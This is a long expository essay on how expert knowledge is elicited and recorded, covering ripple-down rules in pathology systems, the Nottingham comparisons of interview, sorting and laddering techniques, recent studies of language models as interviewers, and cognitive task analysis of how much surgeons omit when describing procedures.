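The program therefore shows the expert case 25 next to case 41. The relevant differences are the last three features in the table, and the expert chooses sickness. The new rule 41 is an exception to rule 25 that gives diagnosis 15 if the patient is sick. When the program runs both cases again, case 41 goes through the same rules as before, meets the new condition and gets diagnosis 15. The patient in case 25 was not sick, so the program stops at rule 25 and the diagnosis is still 11.

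The new rule can only affect patients who would otherwise have got their diagnosis from rule 25. In Garvan-ES1, by contrast, the engineer would probably have edited an existing rule and then had to consider the effect on every patient it covered and every rule that interacted with it.

The expert also had an easier question to answer, because naming one relevant difference between two patients is easier than giving a general account of how to recognise diagnosis 15. The question asks for a justification in the context where Compton and Jansen think experts' justifications are reliable.

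### PEIRS

The first ripple-down system in routine use was PEIRS, short for Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System, which St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney introduced around 1990. In nine months it grew to more than 950 rules, or about five per working day. It covered thyroid tests, blood gases and some other test groups. A staff pathologist with no programming skills maintained it as part of his normal duties.

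Menzies reports that PEIRS covered about 20% of human biochemistry and that its diagnoses were 99% accurate. He also states that a ripple-down system of 2,000 rules needed only a few minutes of maintenance a day. The method allowed only one conclusion per case, so reports that needed several comments required duplicate rules. Later versions removed this restriction.

According to Richards, adding a rule to Labwizard, a commercial successor, takes about a minute of an expert's time, even when the system already has thousands of rules. That doesn't include the time spent reading reports and finding errors, but pathologists were already reading reports as part of their work. By 2009, laboratories had used Labwizard to process an estimated 30 million reports.

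Most of these figures come from people close to the method. Menzies worked in the same university department as Compton, and Richards had researched ripple-down rules herself. Still, the laboratories kept adding rules after the supplier began charging them by usage, which they would hardly have done if the system were not useful.

### Do experts correct better than they dictate?

Experts seem unlikely to mention some of what they know until a mistake prompts them. UT Austin's course notes *Interaction with Expert* describe a program that gave lung cancer as a diagnosis for a 17-year-old with a persistent fever. The physician agreed that the symptoms were consistent with lung cancer but said that nobody would expect it in a patient so young. The correct diagnosis was endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining. A doctor listing the signs of lung cancer in an interview would have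 no reason to add that it is unexpected in teenagers.

Researchers had built software for collecting such corrections before ripple-down rules existed. *Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980), a draft chapter on a program called TEIRESIAS, describes an expert who notices a wrong conclusion, uses the program's explanations to find its cause, and adds a rule to fix it.

Neither R1 nor Garvan-ES1 provides a direct test, because nobody had the same experts dictate some rules and correct others. Psychologists in Nottingham did later compare several interview techniques directly. Gaines and Compton report that rules went into Garvan-ES1 at about two a day and into the ripple-down version at about ten an hour, which is 40 times as fast, assuming an eight-hour day.

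Both versions relied on correction, so the figure leaves open whether correction beats dictation. It does show that correction works much better with good records. The ripple-down version kept the cases and confined each change to one place, and most of the time it saved was probably time that engineers had spent making sure a new rule did not break an old one. Rebuilding a system is also easier than building it the first time, since somebody has already worked out what the diagnoses should be.

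The accuracy figures raise a different doubt, about how much the experts' explanations helped. Researchers took 9,514 thyroid cases, used the first 8,000 to develop rules, and tested the rules on the rest. The hand-made ripple-down rules got 2.8% of the test cases wrong. ID3, a program that learns rules from examples, got 2.71% wrong, and Gaines and Compton's own learning program got 2.31% wrong. Both programs had only each patient's test results and correct diagnosis, so on this task the experts' explanations apparently added little beyond their diagnoses.

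That comparison favours the programs, as Gaines and Compton point out. A learning program can analyse all 8,000 cases at once, while an expert writes each rule in response to a single error. But a new system has few past cases for a program to learn from, and an expert can start correcting it immediately. Experts can also introduce features that a program cannot learn to use because nobody has recorded them, as the pathologists at St Vincent's did when they corrected rules.

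Building a system by correcting one mistake at a time makes it untidy. When Gaines and Compton ran their program on all 9,514 cases, it needed 174 rules to classify every one correctly, while the experts had written 550. McDermott had the same problem with R1 and thought it would need rewriting more than once to stay intelligible. Ripple-down rules leave the system untidy but make this less harmful, because nobody has to understand the whole system to fix one part of it.

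Corrections also depend on who makes them. Menzies describes a study in which geologists built sets of rules for the same subject, then reviewed each other's rules and, after twelve weeks, their own. One geologist agreed with only 8.3% of a colleague's rules and understood only about three-fifths of her own. A ripple-down system helps a little, because an expert who contradicts an earlier decision has to find a difference between the two cases. If there isn't one, the contradiction is obvious.

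The evidence supports a modest version of the claim, that experts who see a specific mistake can usually say what is wrong and give a reason good enough for a new rule. They often miss these details when they describe the job in general, as R1's experts did when they swore they had nothing left to tell. The evidence does not show that their stated reasons are better than what a program could work out from enough of their decisions.

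### Unnoticed errors and unseen cases

People can only correct errors they notice, and they become less likely to notice them as they come to trust a system. The manual for a later version of the pathology software, Pacific Knowledge Systems' *RippleDown Knowledge Builder Ver 8.1* (2020), states that an expert must approve the first report of each kind. After that, the expert can let the software release similar reports automatically. Beamtree (2023), which sells the software, reports that 12 laboratories used it to process over 7.5 million reports in six months of 2011, and that 85.4% were validated automatically.

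That percentage measures how much work the laboratories saved, not how accurate the reports were. No pathologist checked those 6.4 million or so reports before they went out, so an error could lead to a correction only if someone noticed it later, such as a doctor who found the comment odd and called the laboratory.

Checking a new rule against the stored cases can't prevent wrong diagnoses for patients who differ from all of them. In the worked example, the expert could have chosen borderline TSH instead of sickness to distinguish case 41 from case 25. Either choice gives both patients the right diagnosis and passes the check. But suppose the next patient is sick, with the same hormone levels and no entry for borderline TSH. This patient would get diagnosis 15 under the expert's rule and diagnosis 11 under the alternative. The check can't determine which diagnosis is right, and the expert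 may not have thought about it.

Compton, Preston and colleagues, in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* (1996), give two reasons not to ask the expert about such patients in advance. The number of possible combinations of results is huge, and most of them may never occur. Experts' answers also become rather speculative when they have to judge patterns outside their experience.

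Instead, they tried having the program signal when it might need help. For each path through the rules, it recorded the values it had seen for every feature, and it gave a warning when a new case had a value outside that record. In an earlier trial, in which researchers rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand, these warnings caught every error, though they were unnecessary in about 40% of cases. In larger tests with simulated experts, the warnings caught many errors but not all.

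The program checked each feature separately, so it could miss unusual combinations. If a path had already handled men of 80 and pregnant women of 30, a pregnant woman of 80 would cause no warning, because every value in her record would be familiar. Even so, the warnings partly address what McCarthy called brittleness, and in MYCIN's cholera case a warning would have been worth many false alarms.

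Ripple-down rules were designed for tasks in which each case needs a label. R1's task was different because the right place for one component depends on where the others have gone, so a new rule can unintentionally change later steps. In 1996 Compton and colleagues had only proposed a way to extend the method to such tasks, by storing a partly finished case with every rule that had contributed to it. Someone who adds a line to an AI agent's written guide after each error has a similar difficulty, and usually has no stored cases to check the new line against.

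Finally, the cases change over time. Gaines and Compton divided 43,472 thyroid cases from 1979 to 1990 into eight successive blocks and had their program learn rules from each. The rules from the earliest block got 4.34% of cases wrong in the next block and 12.27% in the last. When they instead updated the rules every 500 cases, errors still jumped in 1984, after the hospital changed its procedures at the start of the expert system project.

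Menzies interpreted the continual repairs to Garvan-ES1 differently. He argued that the laboratory equipment had not changed during the project, so the maintainers should eventually have finished if they were approaching a fixed truth. They never did, which he took as a sign that knowledge changes as people use it. The shifting data suggest a simpler explanation for at least some of the repairs, although the maintainers still found things to fix even as errors fell steadily after 1985. Menzies also admitted that the rules' growth over time fitted a slowing curve about as well as a straight line.

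The people who paid for PEIRS budgeted for permanent maintenance because they assumed an expert would review its diagnoses and change some of its rules every day.

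## The Nottingham experiments: which elicitation techniques recover the most

Before experts can correct a program, somebody has to get enough rules out of an expert to build it. Most knowledge engineers began with an interview. By the late 1980s they could also ask the expert to think aloud, sort cards or play a version of twenty questions, but they had little evidence about which technique worked best. Psychologists at the University of Nottingham and their collaborators tried to find out in experiments published mainly between 1987 and 1994.

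In the guide *Eliciting Expertise*, Shadbolt, one of the researchers, divides the techniques into natural and contrived. In natural techniques, experts do something they might do anyway, such as explaining their work or solving a problem while someone watches. In contrived techniques, they do an unfamiliar task, such as sorting cards.

### Interviews, thinking aloud and past incidents

In a structured interview, the engineer plans the questions in advance. Shadbolt's version has three steps:

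1. Ask the expert for a ten-minute outline of the task, covering the possible outcomes, what affects the choice between them, and the main rules.
2. Take each rule in turn and ask when it applies and when it does not.
3. Repeat step 2 until the expert has nothing new to add.

In step 2 the engineer keeps to a short list of questions. "Why would you do that?" turns a statement into a rule. "Is that always the case?" shows the rule's limits, and asking what would happen if some condition were false produces rules for other situations. In one interview, a geologist said he would look at a rock's grain size. When the engineer asked why, the geologist explained that coarse crystals mean the rock cooled slowly, deep underground. The engineer could then write a rule and record the reason for it. Most of MYCIN's rules lacked such a reason.

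Interviews are limited because experts can only tell an interviewer what they can put into words. After years of practice, many say they don't know how they do it. Shadbolt also warns that experts often make a good decision and then give a spurious justification for it, so asking "why" can produce a reason that played no part in the decision.

Protocol analysis avoids some of this by recording the expert at work. The engineer learns enough about the field to follow the work, chooses a few representative problems, and lets the expert practise thinking aloud on something simple. The expert then solves the problems aloud, and the engineer transcribes the recording and breaks it into facts and rules. A second expert can provide the commentary instead, or the first can comment afterwards while watching the recording.

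In one of Shadbolt's transcripts, a geologist almost immediately identifies a coarse-grained rock as Shap granite, "just because everybody's seen" it. The geologist goes through most of the evidence only afterwards, including the cleavage of the crystals, the clear quartz and the flakes of black mica. This list may describe how to check the answer rather than how the geologist reached it, though it would still make a useful rule for a program. Talking through a task can also disrupt the skill, as drivers find when they try to attend to their every action.

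Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method for fast-moving work such as firefighting and acute medical care. A session lasts about two hours and concerns one real incident:

1. The expert recounts an incident in which their decisions mattered.
2. The expert and the engineer build a timeline and mark each decision on it.
3. They go through the timeline again, and the engineer asks what the expert saw, heard or smelled at each point, and whether it brought an earlier incident to mind.
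4. On a last pass, the engineer asks what a novice might have done wrong and what would have changed the decision.

This works badly if the expert handled only one part of the incident, or has dealt with so many incidents that they merge in memory. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) gives a shorter version that starts from the expert's most recent case. It also lists questions about particular kinds of episode, such as a time when the expert's judgement conflicted with the equipment's readings.

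Experts can often state things that no manual contains. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting how many floors of the city-centre buildings she could see. If she couldn't see the tenth floor by 10 a.m., pilots would not be able to take off until after lunch. Hoffman doubted that any official procedure would include such a rule.

### Sorting, laddering and twenty questions

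In a card sort, the engineer writes the names of items on cards and asks the expert to sort them into piles and label each pile. The expert then keeps re-sorting the same cards in different ways until they can't think of another. One geologist sorted 18 igneous rocks in seven ways, including by grain size, colour, density and whether they contained quartz.

The engineer can read rules from the results, but the rules are clumsy. The rule for andesite has seven conditions, and some are redundant, because fine-grained igneous rocks form at the surface anyway. Dunite, lherzolite and peridotite landed in the same pile in all seven sorts, so the engineer would have needed at least one more sort to tell them apart.

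In a laddered grid, the expert and the engineer draw a diagram of the field together. The engineer starts with one item and uses standard questions to move around:

- down, by asking for examples of it;
- across, by asking for alternatives to it;
- up, by asking what several items have in common;
- between two items, by asking for the key difference.

Shadbolt's geology examples also show why an engineer should not rely on one session. Dacite is fine-grained in the card sort and medium-grained in the laddering session, and granodiorite is coarse in one and medium in the other. The answers may come from different geologists or from one who was inconsistent. Either way, an engineer who built a program from a single session would have used one answer without learning of the disagreement.

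The limited-information task reverses the roles. The engineer has a problem in mind, and the expert must ask for every fact needed to solve it. In one session, a specialist in lighting for factory inspection asked about the industry, the size of the object, how many surfaces to inspect and what the fault looked like. The fault was half-inch pencil marks on dark, unfinished wood. The questions showed what information the specialist needed and in what order, which a general description of the job might have omitted.

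### A small repertory grid

The repertory grid comes from the psychology of personality. The engineer shows the expert three items and asks which two are alike and how the third differs. The expert then rates all the items on a scale based on that difference. Shadbolt's example uses planets, and the version below adds made-up ratings.

The engineer first shows an astronomer Mercury, Venus and Jupiter. The astronomer says that Mercury and Venus are small and Jupiter is big, so size becomes the first scale. Suppose comparing another three planets then adds a scale for distance from the Sun. Venus and Earth have the same ratings on both scales, so the scales don't distinguish them yet.

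The engineer then shows Venus, Earth and Mars. The astronomer pairs Earth with Mars because each rotates once in about 24 hours, while Venus takes 243 days. The astronomer had not mentioned spin before, and it becomes the third scale.

| | Size (1 small, 7 big) | Distance (1 near, 7 far) | Spin (1 slow, 7 fast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Venus | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Earth | 3 | 2 | 5 |
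| Mars | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Jupiter | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Saturn | 6 | 6 | 7 |

The engineer measures how similar two planets are by adding up the differences between their ratings, dividing by the largest possible total (6 per scale), and subtracting the result from 100%. Venus and Earth differed by 0 out of 12 on the first two scales, so their similarity was 100%. With spin included, they differ by 4 out of 18, and their similarity falls to 78%. Jupiter and Saturn differ by 2 out of 18, a similarity of 89%.

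These figures can also reveal groups that the expert has not named. In Shadbolt's full grid of seven scales, the software paired Jupiter with Saturn and Uranus with Neptune, then joined the two pairs at about 80% similarity. An astronomer would recognise the four as the gas giants. The software also suggests rules, such as "big planets have rings", which was right in seven of eight cases. With so few planets, some of these patterns will be coincidences, so the engineer still has to ask the expert about them.

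The comparison of three makes the expert's job easier in much the same way as the pairs of cases in ripple-down rules.

### What each technique can reach

In Collins's terms, all these techniques work best for eliciting relational tacit knowledge, which people could state but haven't. Some also provide evidence about somatic knowledge, which is held in the body and brain.

| Technique | Relational | Somatic |
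|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | yes, if the engineer asks the right question | no |
| Thinking aloud | yes | clues, from what the expert looks at and does |
| Critical decision method | yes, including exceptions from past cases | clues, from what the expert saw, heard or smelled |
| Card sort | yes, including distinctions the expert had not noticed | results only, if the cards are pictures |
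| Laddered grid | yes | no |
| Limited-information task | yes, including the order of questions | no |
| Repertory grid | yes, including distinctions the expert had not noticed | results only, through ratings |

"Results only" means that a radiologist could sort X-rays into the right piles without being able to say what distinguishes one pile from another. Someone else could see from the piles what the radiologist decided, but not how to make the same decisions.

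None of the techniques recovers collective tacit knowledge, except for fragments that one member of the community can put into words. The engineer usually questions one person, away from the people whose reactions guide that person's work, and ends up with rules that take further know-how to apply.

### How the Nottingham team compared techniques

The core experiments compared four techniques: two natural ones (the structured interview and thinking aloud) and two contrived ones (the card sort and the laddered grid). Each participant did one natural technique and then one contrived one. The team used this design with igneous rocks, glacial features, flint tools and pottery. The participants for rocks and glacial features were students, 32 in each experiment. For flint tools and pottery, Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues used experts, eight in each field, in *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation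 techniques* (1990). If they divided the experts evenly, only four in each field tried each technique.

*The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods* (Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow, 1999) explains how the techniques were scored. The researchers rewrote everything a participant had said as if-then rules in simple English and counted the conditions. "If the rock is coarse-grained and acidic, it may be granite" would count as two. They divided the total by the minutes spent running the session, transcribing it and writing the rules. A 40-minute session that took 80 minutes to write up and produced 60 conditions would score 0.5 conditions per minute.

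Thinking aloud was the least efficient of the four techniques, though it was commonly used. It captured a large amount of knowledge, including some that was hard to get in other ways, but it took a great deal of work. The contrived techniques did well and tended to produce different knowledge from the natural ones, which is a good reason to use one of each. Experts often felt they were doing badly at sorting or laddering when the results were at least as good as those from an interview.

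Part of the contrived techniques' advantage comes from the scoring. Sorting and laddering produce tidy results that are quick to write up, whereas a transcript of someone thinking aloud takes hours. Counting conditions also inflates the scores of padded rules. The andesite rule would earn seven points, and a better rule without the redundant conditions would earn fewer.

Card sorting did less well in an earlier case study. In *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, Schweickert, Burton and colleagues (1987) worked with a lighting specialist and found that a structured interview and twenty questions produced about the same number of rules, while a card sort produced fewer. When they later sent her the rules, she accepted a similar proportion from each technique, so there was no evident difference in accuracy.

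Other experiments in the series compared software and pen-and-paper versions of sorting and laddering. The software versions did no better, but they were prototypes, and a poor screen layout could have hidden the benefits of a good technique.

### Missing knowledge and plausible nonsense

The most important result for anyone writing a specification is how much the students left out. In the experiment on igneous rocks, the researchers compared what each student said with a complete body of knowledge supplied by their teachers. The 32 students together covered the subject well, but each one covered only about 30% of it. They could do the task, since they made very few mistakes when they identified rocks aloud, but they didn't say much of what they needed to know to do it.

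The 30% figure comes from students, who may explain themselves differently from experts. Nobody could produce the same figure for real experts, whose knowledge most needed recording, because there was no complete body of knowledge to compare their answers with. This was one of the main limits that Shadbolt and colleagues acknowledged in 1999.

Burton and colleagues also found that people who knew nothing about a field produced plausible knowledge bases from common sense alone when put through the same procedures. So a long list of sensible-looking rules does not show that the engineer has learned anything from the expert.

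The small numbers of experts also made the results less reliable. Burton and colleagues found that showing experts the rules from an earlier session affected how much they produced in the next, but the effect did not appear in a later experiment with a sample three times as large. Nearly all the tasks involved identifying or diagnosing something, so we can infer little from the results about a configuration job like R1's.

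The experiments also assume that the knowledge is already in the expert's head. Chan and Benbasat (1991), in *Case research on knowledge acquisition*, observed a project in which a law professor and a doctoral student built a program to find precedents in negligence cases. Over six meetings, the two worked out a new scheme for classifying cases. The student, a lawyer with ten years of practice, contributed some of the categories. A count of what the professor already knew would have missed much of what happened in those meetings.

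The Nottingham results support questioning more than one expert and combining an interview with a sorting or laddering task, but they don't support a precise ranking of the techniques.

### Tough cases

In 1987 Robert Hoffman proposed a stricter way to measure what a technique yields. In his study of people who interpret aerial photographs, he counted the informative statements that each technique produced per minute, including the time he spent preparing and analysing the session. A statement was informative only if it was not already in his notes from books and other documents. He later wrote that it would have made no sense to take up an expert's time by asking what limestone is. The Nottingham measure left out preparation time and counted facts that an engineer could have looked up.

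Hoffman argued that routine cases reveal little, because experts deal with them quickly and out of habit. He recommended tough or unusual cases, which force experts to reason their way to an answer, and limited-information tasks, which withhold information they normally rely on. This fits McDermott's experience with R1, where unusual orders brought out about two-thirds of the rules. But somebody has to recognise a tough case before the session, which requires some of the knowledge the engineer is trying to get.

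### Language models as interviewers

In the Nottingham experiments, people had to transcribe every session and turn it into rules, but a language model can now do most of that in minutes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 45-minute session of thinking aloud produces 90 conditions and takes 315 minutes to write up, while a laddering session of the same length produces 45 conditions and takes 45 minutes to write up. Thinking aloud then yields 0.25 conditions per minute of total time, and laddering yields 0.5. If writing up takes only five minutes in both cases, thinking aloud yields 1.8 and laddering 0.9. The poor result for thinking aloud in 1990 is therefore a weak reason to avoid it now.

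*BC Protocol* (2026) similarly argues that drawing out deep knowledge was uneconomical in the 1980s partly because engineers had to force it into if-then rules. Developers can now train a language model on an expert's reasoning in the ordinary sentences experts naturally use.

Models can also conduct the interviews. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) describes a ChatGPT-based interviewer instructed to ask one question at a time and to request a concrete example whenever an answer was vague. *LLMREI* (2025) tested a model on interviews about what a piece of software should do, and about half of the model's questions depended strongly on the person's earlier answers. This suggests the model was a competent interviewer, but it doesn't measure how much the model missed.

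*Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive recovery figure. Its agent had to describe a company's data table by questioning employees, starting with only the table's name and its columns. After each answer, it updated its description, scored the new version out of ten, noted what was missing and decided whether to ask the same employee again or try someone else. It recovered the full description in 94.9% of 864 simulations, and could do so without speaking to the one specialist who knew everything.

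But the employees were language models too, and the simulation had given them facts about the table to pass on. The agent had to find out who knew what, a real problem in large companies that the Nottingham experiments did not cover. It did not have to deal with a person who knows something and cannot say it, so the 94.9% should not be compared with the students' 30%.

Even simulated people can expose faults in an interviewer. *LadderTeam* (2026) tested a model that asked chains of questions about how easy software was to use, while a second model judged its progress. The interviews reached an end point in 99.1% of chains, but the final answer was right in only 81.0%, and a persistent fault was stopping too early. Shadbolt's third step, to continue until the expert has nothing new to add, is apparently hard for a model to follow.

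*MimiTalk* (2025) used real people, comparing 121 interviews by a model with 1,271 by humans. It rated the model's interviews as richer in information and more coherent. However, the human interviews came from media transcripts, and journalists are not trying to build a specification. In a smaller, more relevant study in the same paper, ten researchers conducted interviews with and without the model, then analysed the results blind. The model drew out more technical detail and franker views on sensitive subjects, while human interviewers were better on cultural matters. This difference is roughly what Collins would expect, but ten researchers are too few to confirm it.

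### Inferring the rules without an interview

A model can also infer what experts know from what they do, without interviewing them. Chan and Benbasat call this an indirect method, unlike a direct one, in which experts describe their own work. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods for mathematics tutors replying to children's mistakes.

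The direct version was a three-step guide that other researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors. For the indirect version, Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write down how the experts think after showing it 320 conversations with both a novice's and an expert's reply to each mistake. They also had the model write a guide without seeing any conversations. They then gave people who had never tutored mathematics one of these guides or no guide, and had GPT-4o score their replies out of ten for usefulness and caring.

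| Guide given to novices | Points behind the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Written by the model without conversations | 0.48 |
| From interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Inferred by the model from 320 conversations | −0.09 |

Novices with the inferred guide scored about as well as the experts, and clearly better than novices with the interview guide. In the second and third rows, the guide from interviews with four experts was not detectably better than the one the model wrote from general knowledge. This resembles the Nottingham finding about people who knew nothing of a field, and it suggests a simpler version of Hoffman's measure. Before interviewing an expert, an engineer can ask a model to describe the task, and then count only what the expert adds to that description.

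The paper's title overstates its results. About four-fifths of the inferred guide's advantage over the interview guide was in caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. In a separate test, replies that GPT-4o wrote using the inferred guide scored higher than the experts' own. A guide that only described what the experts did should not have led to higher scores than theirs, so the scores probably also depend on something else, such as explicit warmth. The interview guide was also awkward to use, since two of its three steps required the tutor to choose from ten options.

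Two of those options were to encourage and to motivate the student. The interviews had recorded encouragement as one choice among many, whereas the inferred guide told tutors to acknowledge the student's effort at the start and to end on a positive note. The experts may not have mentioned how often they do this, which is hard for them to judge but easy to see in 320 replies. Or the model may have added general advice about good teaching that it didn't get from the conversations, since the guide it wrote without any conversations also had two steps about caring. Counting how many of the experts' replies contain encouragement would help to decide between these explanations.

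## Surgeons describing an emergency operation: how much experts leave out

The Nottingham team could not measure how much experts left out, because they had no complete list to compare the experts' accounts with. Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) made such a list by interviewing several surgeons about the same operation and merging their answers. They then checked what individual surgeons had said against the merged list.

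The operation was an open cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure for a patient who cannot breathe when doctors cannot pass a tube through the mouth or nose. The surgeon cuts through the skin at the front of the neck, then through a membrane just below the Adam's apple, and puts a breathing tube into the opening.

### What three surgeons left out

In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching the procedure and compared the transcripts with a list of 46 steps.

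| Kind of step | Number on the list | Average share omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Action | 27 | 51% |
| Decision | 5 | 73% |

The surgeons mentioned about half of the actions but explained how to perform only 13% of them.

The 73% figure for decisions comes from a very small sample. With three surgeons and five decisions, there were 15 possible omissions, and the surgeons made 11 of them. If one surgeon had mentioned one more decision, the figure would have been 67%. A single omission changes the figure for actions less, because there were 81 possible omissions, but these still come from only three people.

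The researchers then interviewed the same three surgeons. Each first described the procedure freely, and on average they covered 44% of the 46 steps, or about 20. After structured questions, the average rose to 66%, or about 31.

Most of that gain probably came from the questions rather than from having another try. The free description was already a second try, and it was hardly better than the lesson, in which the surgeons had covered about 40% of the list. Even with the questions, each surgeon left out about 15 steps.

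### From six interviews to one checklist

The interviews were a form of cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding out what skilled people notice, decide and do during a task. (The critical decision method belongs to the same family.) Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, describe how the USC group applied it to cricothyrotomy:

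1. An analyst interviews six trauma surgeons separately. The questions cover the goal, the equipment, the main steps, when to operate and when not to, each action and decision, and the standard for success. For each decision, the analyst asks what conditions would lead the surgeon to choose each alternative.
2. The analysts turn each transcript into a written procedure and send it back to the surgeon to correct.
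3. They merge the six corrected procedures into one "gold standard" document, which all six surgeons review.
4. They pick out the critical decisions, combine them with the actions to make a checklist, and ask the surgeons to review that too.

The questions can be quite specific. *Understanding the Cognitive Demands, Skills, and Assessment Approaches for Endotracheal Intubation*, which is about inserting a breathing tube through the mouth, includes a question about what the clinician sees or feels when the blade is in the right position. Asking such questions well is also a skill, which *Expertise in Cognitive Task Analysis Interviews* describes as largely implicit. Its researchers had to analyse an expert interviewer's transcripts to find out what the interviewer was doing.

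Merging several interviews helps if different surgeons leave out different steps. If three surgeons each mentioned 66% of the steps and their omissions were unrelated, together they would miss only about 4% of the steps. The real figure is probably higher, because a step that seems too obvious for one expert to mention is likely to seem obvious to the others.

But a merged list can also make people look more forgetful than they are. Suppose three surgeons each use ten steps, six that they all share and four that are personal habits. The merged list has 18 steps, so a surgeon who described everything he did would still cover only 56% of it. Having all the surgeons review the list helps if they strike out steps they don't use, but a reviewer may well leave in a colleague's harmless habit.

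The researchers in the 2014 study interviewed three more surgeons when they made the list. If they also used their interviews with the three surgeons they were testing, those surgeons' answers to the structured questions helped decide what counted as a step, which would make the 66% too high. If they used only the interviews with the new surgeons, the list may have lacked steps that the tested surgeons mentioned.

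Every step on the list was something a surgeon had put into words, so the study can measure only what surgeons could say but left out, not what none of them could express. For example, Campbell and colleagues' checklist includes confirming the location of the membrane by touch, but it doesn't describe what the membrane feels like. The checklist also leaves out some of what the interviews gathered. Only the first of its 17 items is about when to operate, and none has the form "if this happens, do that".

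### A routine procedure for comparison

The USC group had already tried the method on colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera. For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons, all recognised as outstanding teachers, while each taught a junior doctor who was only watching. They told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. The main investigator then reviewed the films with the surgeons, asked about their decisions, and made one checklist of 26 steps and another of decisions.

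| | Steps mentioned | Steps explained ("how to") | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

On average, the surgeons left out 48% of the steps and 65% of the decisions, close to the cricothyrotomy results. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that they had only one analyst and no outside standard to check the list against, and that different experts might have produced different results. The analysis took about 30 hours.

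The surgeons may have had innocent reasons for leaving out some of the steps on the checklists. The first step is to obtain the patient's consent, which a surgeon may not mention because it happened before the lesson. Another is to remove polyps, which not every patient has. The junior doctor could also see much of what the surgeon was doing, but the researchers scored only the surgeon's words, so they would have counted a step as omitted if the surgeon silently showed the doctor how to turn the dials.

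### Does practice make steps harder to report?

Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to automaticity. A beginner knows the steps as separate facts and has to think about each one. With years of practice, the steps blend together, and the surgeon performs them faster and mostly without conscious attention. Sullivan and colleagues argue that surgeons leave steps out of a description because experts have "literally lost access" to them. In Collins's terms, the knowledge has become somatic, like a typist's knowledge of where the keys are.

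The surgeons might instead have left things out to avoid overloading a beginner. Sullivan and colleagues tried to rule this out by asking them after the procedure, with no student to consider, to describe it in full and add anything they had missed. The surgeons still could not give every step and decision. This is evidence that the omissions came from automaticity, or at least that concern for the beginner doesn't fully explain them.

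But automaticity doesn't fit the cricothyrotomy results so well. Campbell and colleagues note that even expert surgeons rarely perform the operation. If omissions came mainly from constant repetition, we would expect more of them in colonoscopy, which colorectal surgeons do routinely, yet the rates were similar. Surgeons do make incisions and hold back tissue all the time, so those parts of a cricothyrotomy may be automatic, but the decision whether to perform one seems less likely to be.

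Structured questions also recovered about 11 more steps per surgeon, which would be surprising if the surgeons had lost all access to those steps. Perhaps they had forgotten the steps and only needed a reminder. Or perhaps they inferred the steps from the film or their knowledge of anatomy instead of remembering them.

### When people can report their own thinking

Psychologists have argued about that last possibility since the 1970s. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson claimed that people often have no direct access to the causes of their own judgements. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.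 In other experiments, people who had only heard about a situation gave much the same explanations as those who had been in it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory that an outsider could have supplied.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that whether people can report their thinking depends on what the researcher asks, and when. In their model, people can report information while they are attending to it and for a short time afterwards, as when they say aloud the numbers in a mental calculation. But someone asked later why they preferred a pair of stockings may never have attended to the cause, so they have to infer it. Ericsson and Simon thought that many of Nisbett and Wilson's examples were like the stockings case and did not count against thinking aloud.

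The two sides agree that surgeons can't report automatic steps, because they don't attend to them. The two sides disagree about how much of the rest people can report. Ericsson and Simon seem to have the better case, because they can explain both the stockings experiment and the many tasks in which people's spoken thoughts match what they do.

Their distinction also helps in judging the surgeons' answers. If a surgeon says she makes a vertical cut and then a transverse one, anyone watching can check this. But if she says she decided to stop pushing the camera because the patient seemed uncomfortable, she is giving a cause, and the real cue may have been a slight resistance in her hand. In cognitive task analysis, interviewers ask for the conditions behind each decision, often long after the event, and this kind of question worried both sides.

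The six surgeons' review of the merged document doesn't help much. If people draw their explanations from shared theories of what is reasonable, all six could agree on the same wrong explanation. A better check would be to watch several operations and see whether the surgeons' choices follow the conditions they gave.

### Does the fuller description help learners?

Campbell and colleagues tested their gold standard by teaching from it. They randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to a course based on the interviews (12 learners) or to the usual course (14). Both courses had a slide lecture, a demonstration on a model, and practice with feedback. Five surgeons then scored the learners as they performed the procedure on a model, without knowing which course each had taken.

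| | Interview-based course | Usual course |
|---|---|---|
| Performing the procedure (out of 19) | 17.75 | 15.14 |
| Confidence (out of 140) | 126.10 | 110.67 |
| Written knowledge test | 18.17 | 16.71 |

The differences in performance and confidence were statistically significant, but the difference in knowledge was not. Learners on the new course scored about two and a half points higher on performance, which could matter a good deal if one of those points is for checking that the tube is in the right place.

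However, the researchers scored performance with the checklist from the gold standard, which they had also used to write the new course's slides, its script and the aid that learners followed during practice. The other group had a detailed step-by-step lecture, but nobody had designed it around the test, so it is not surprising that the group that took the new course did better.

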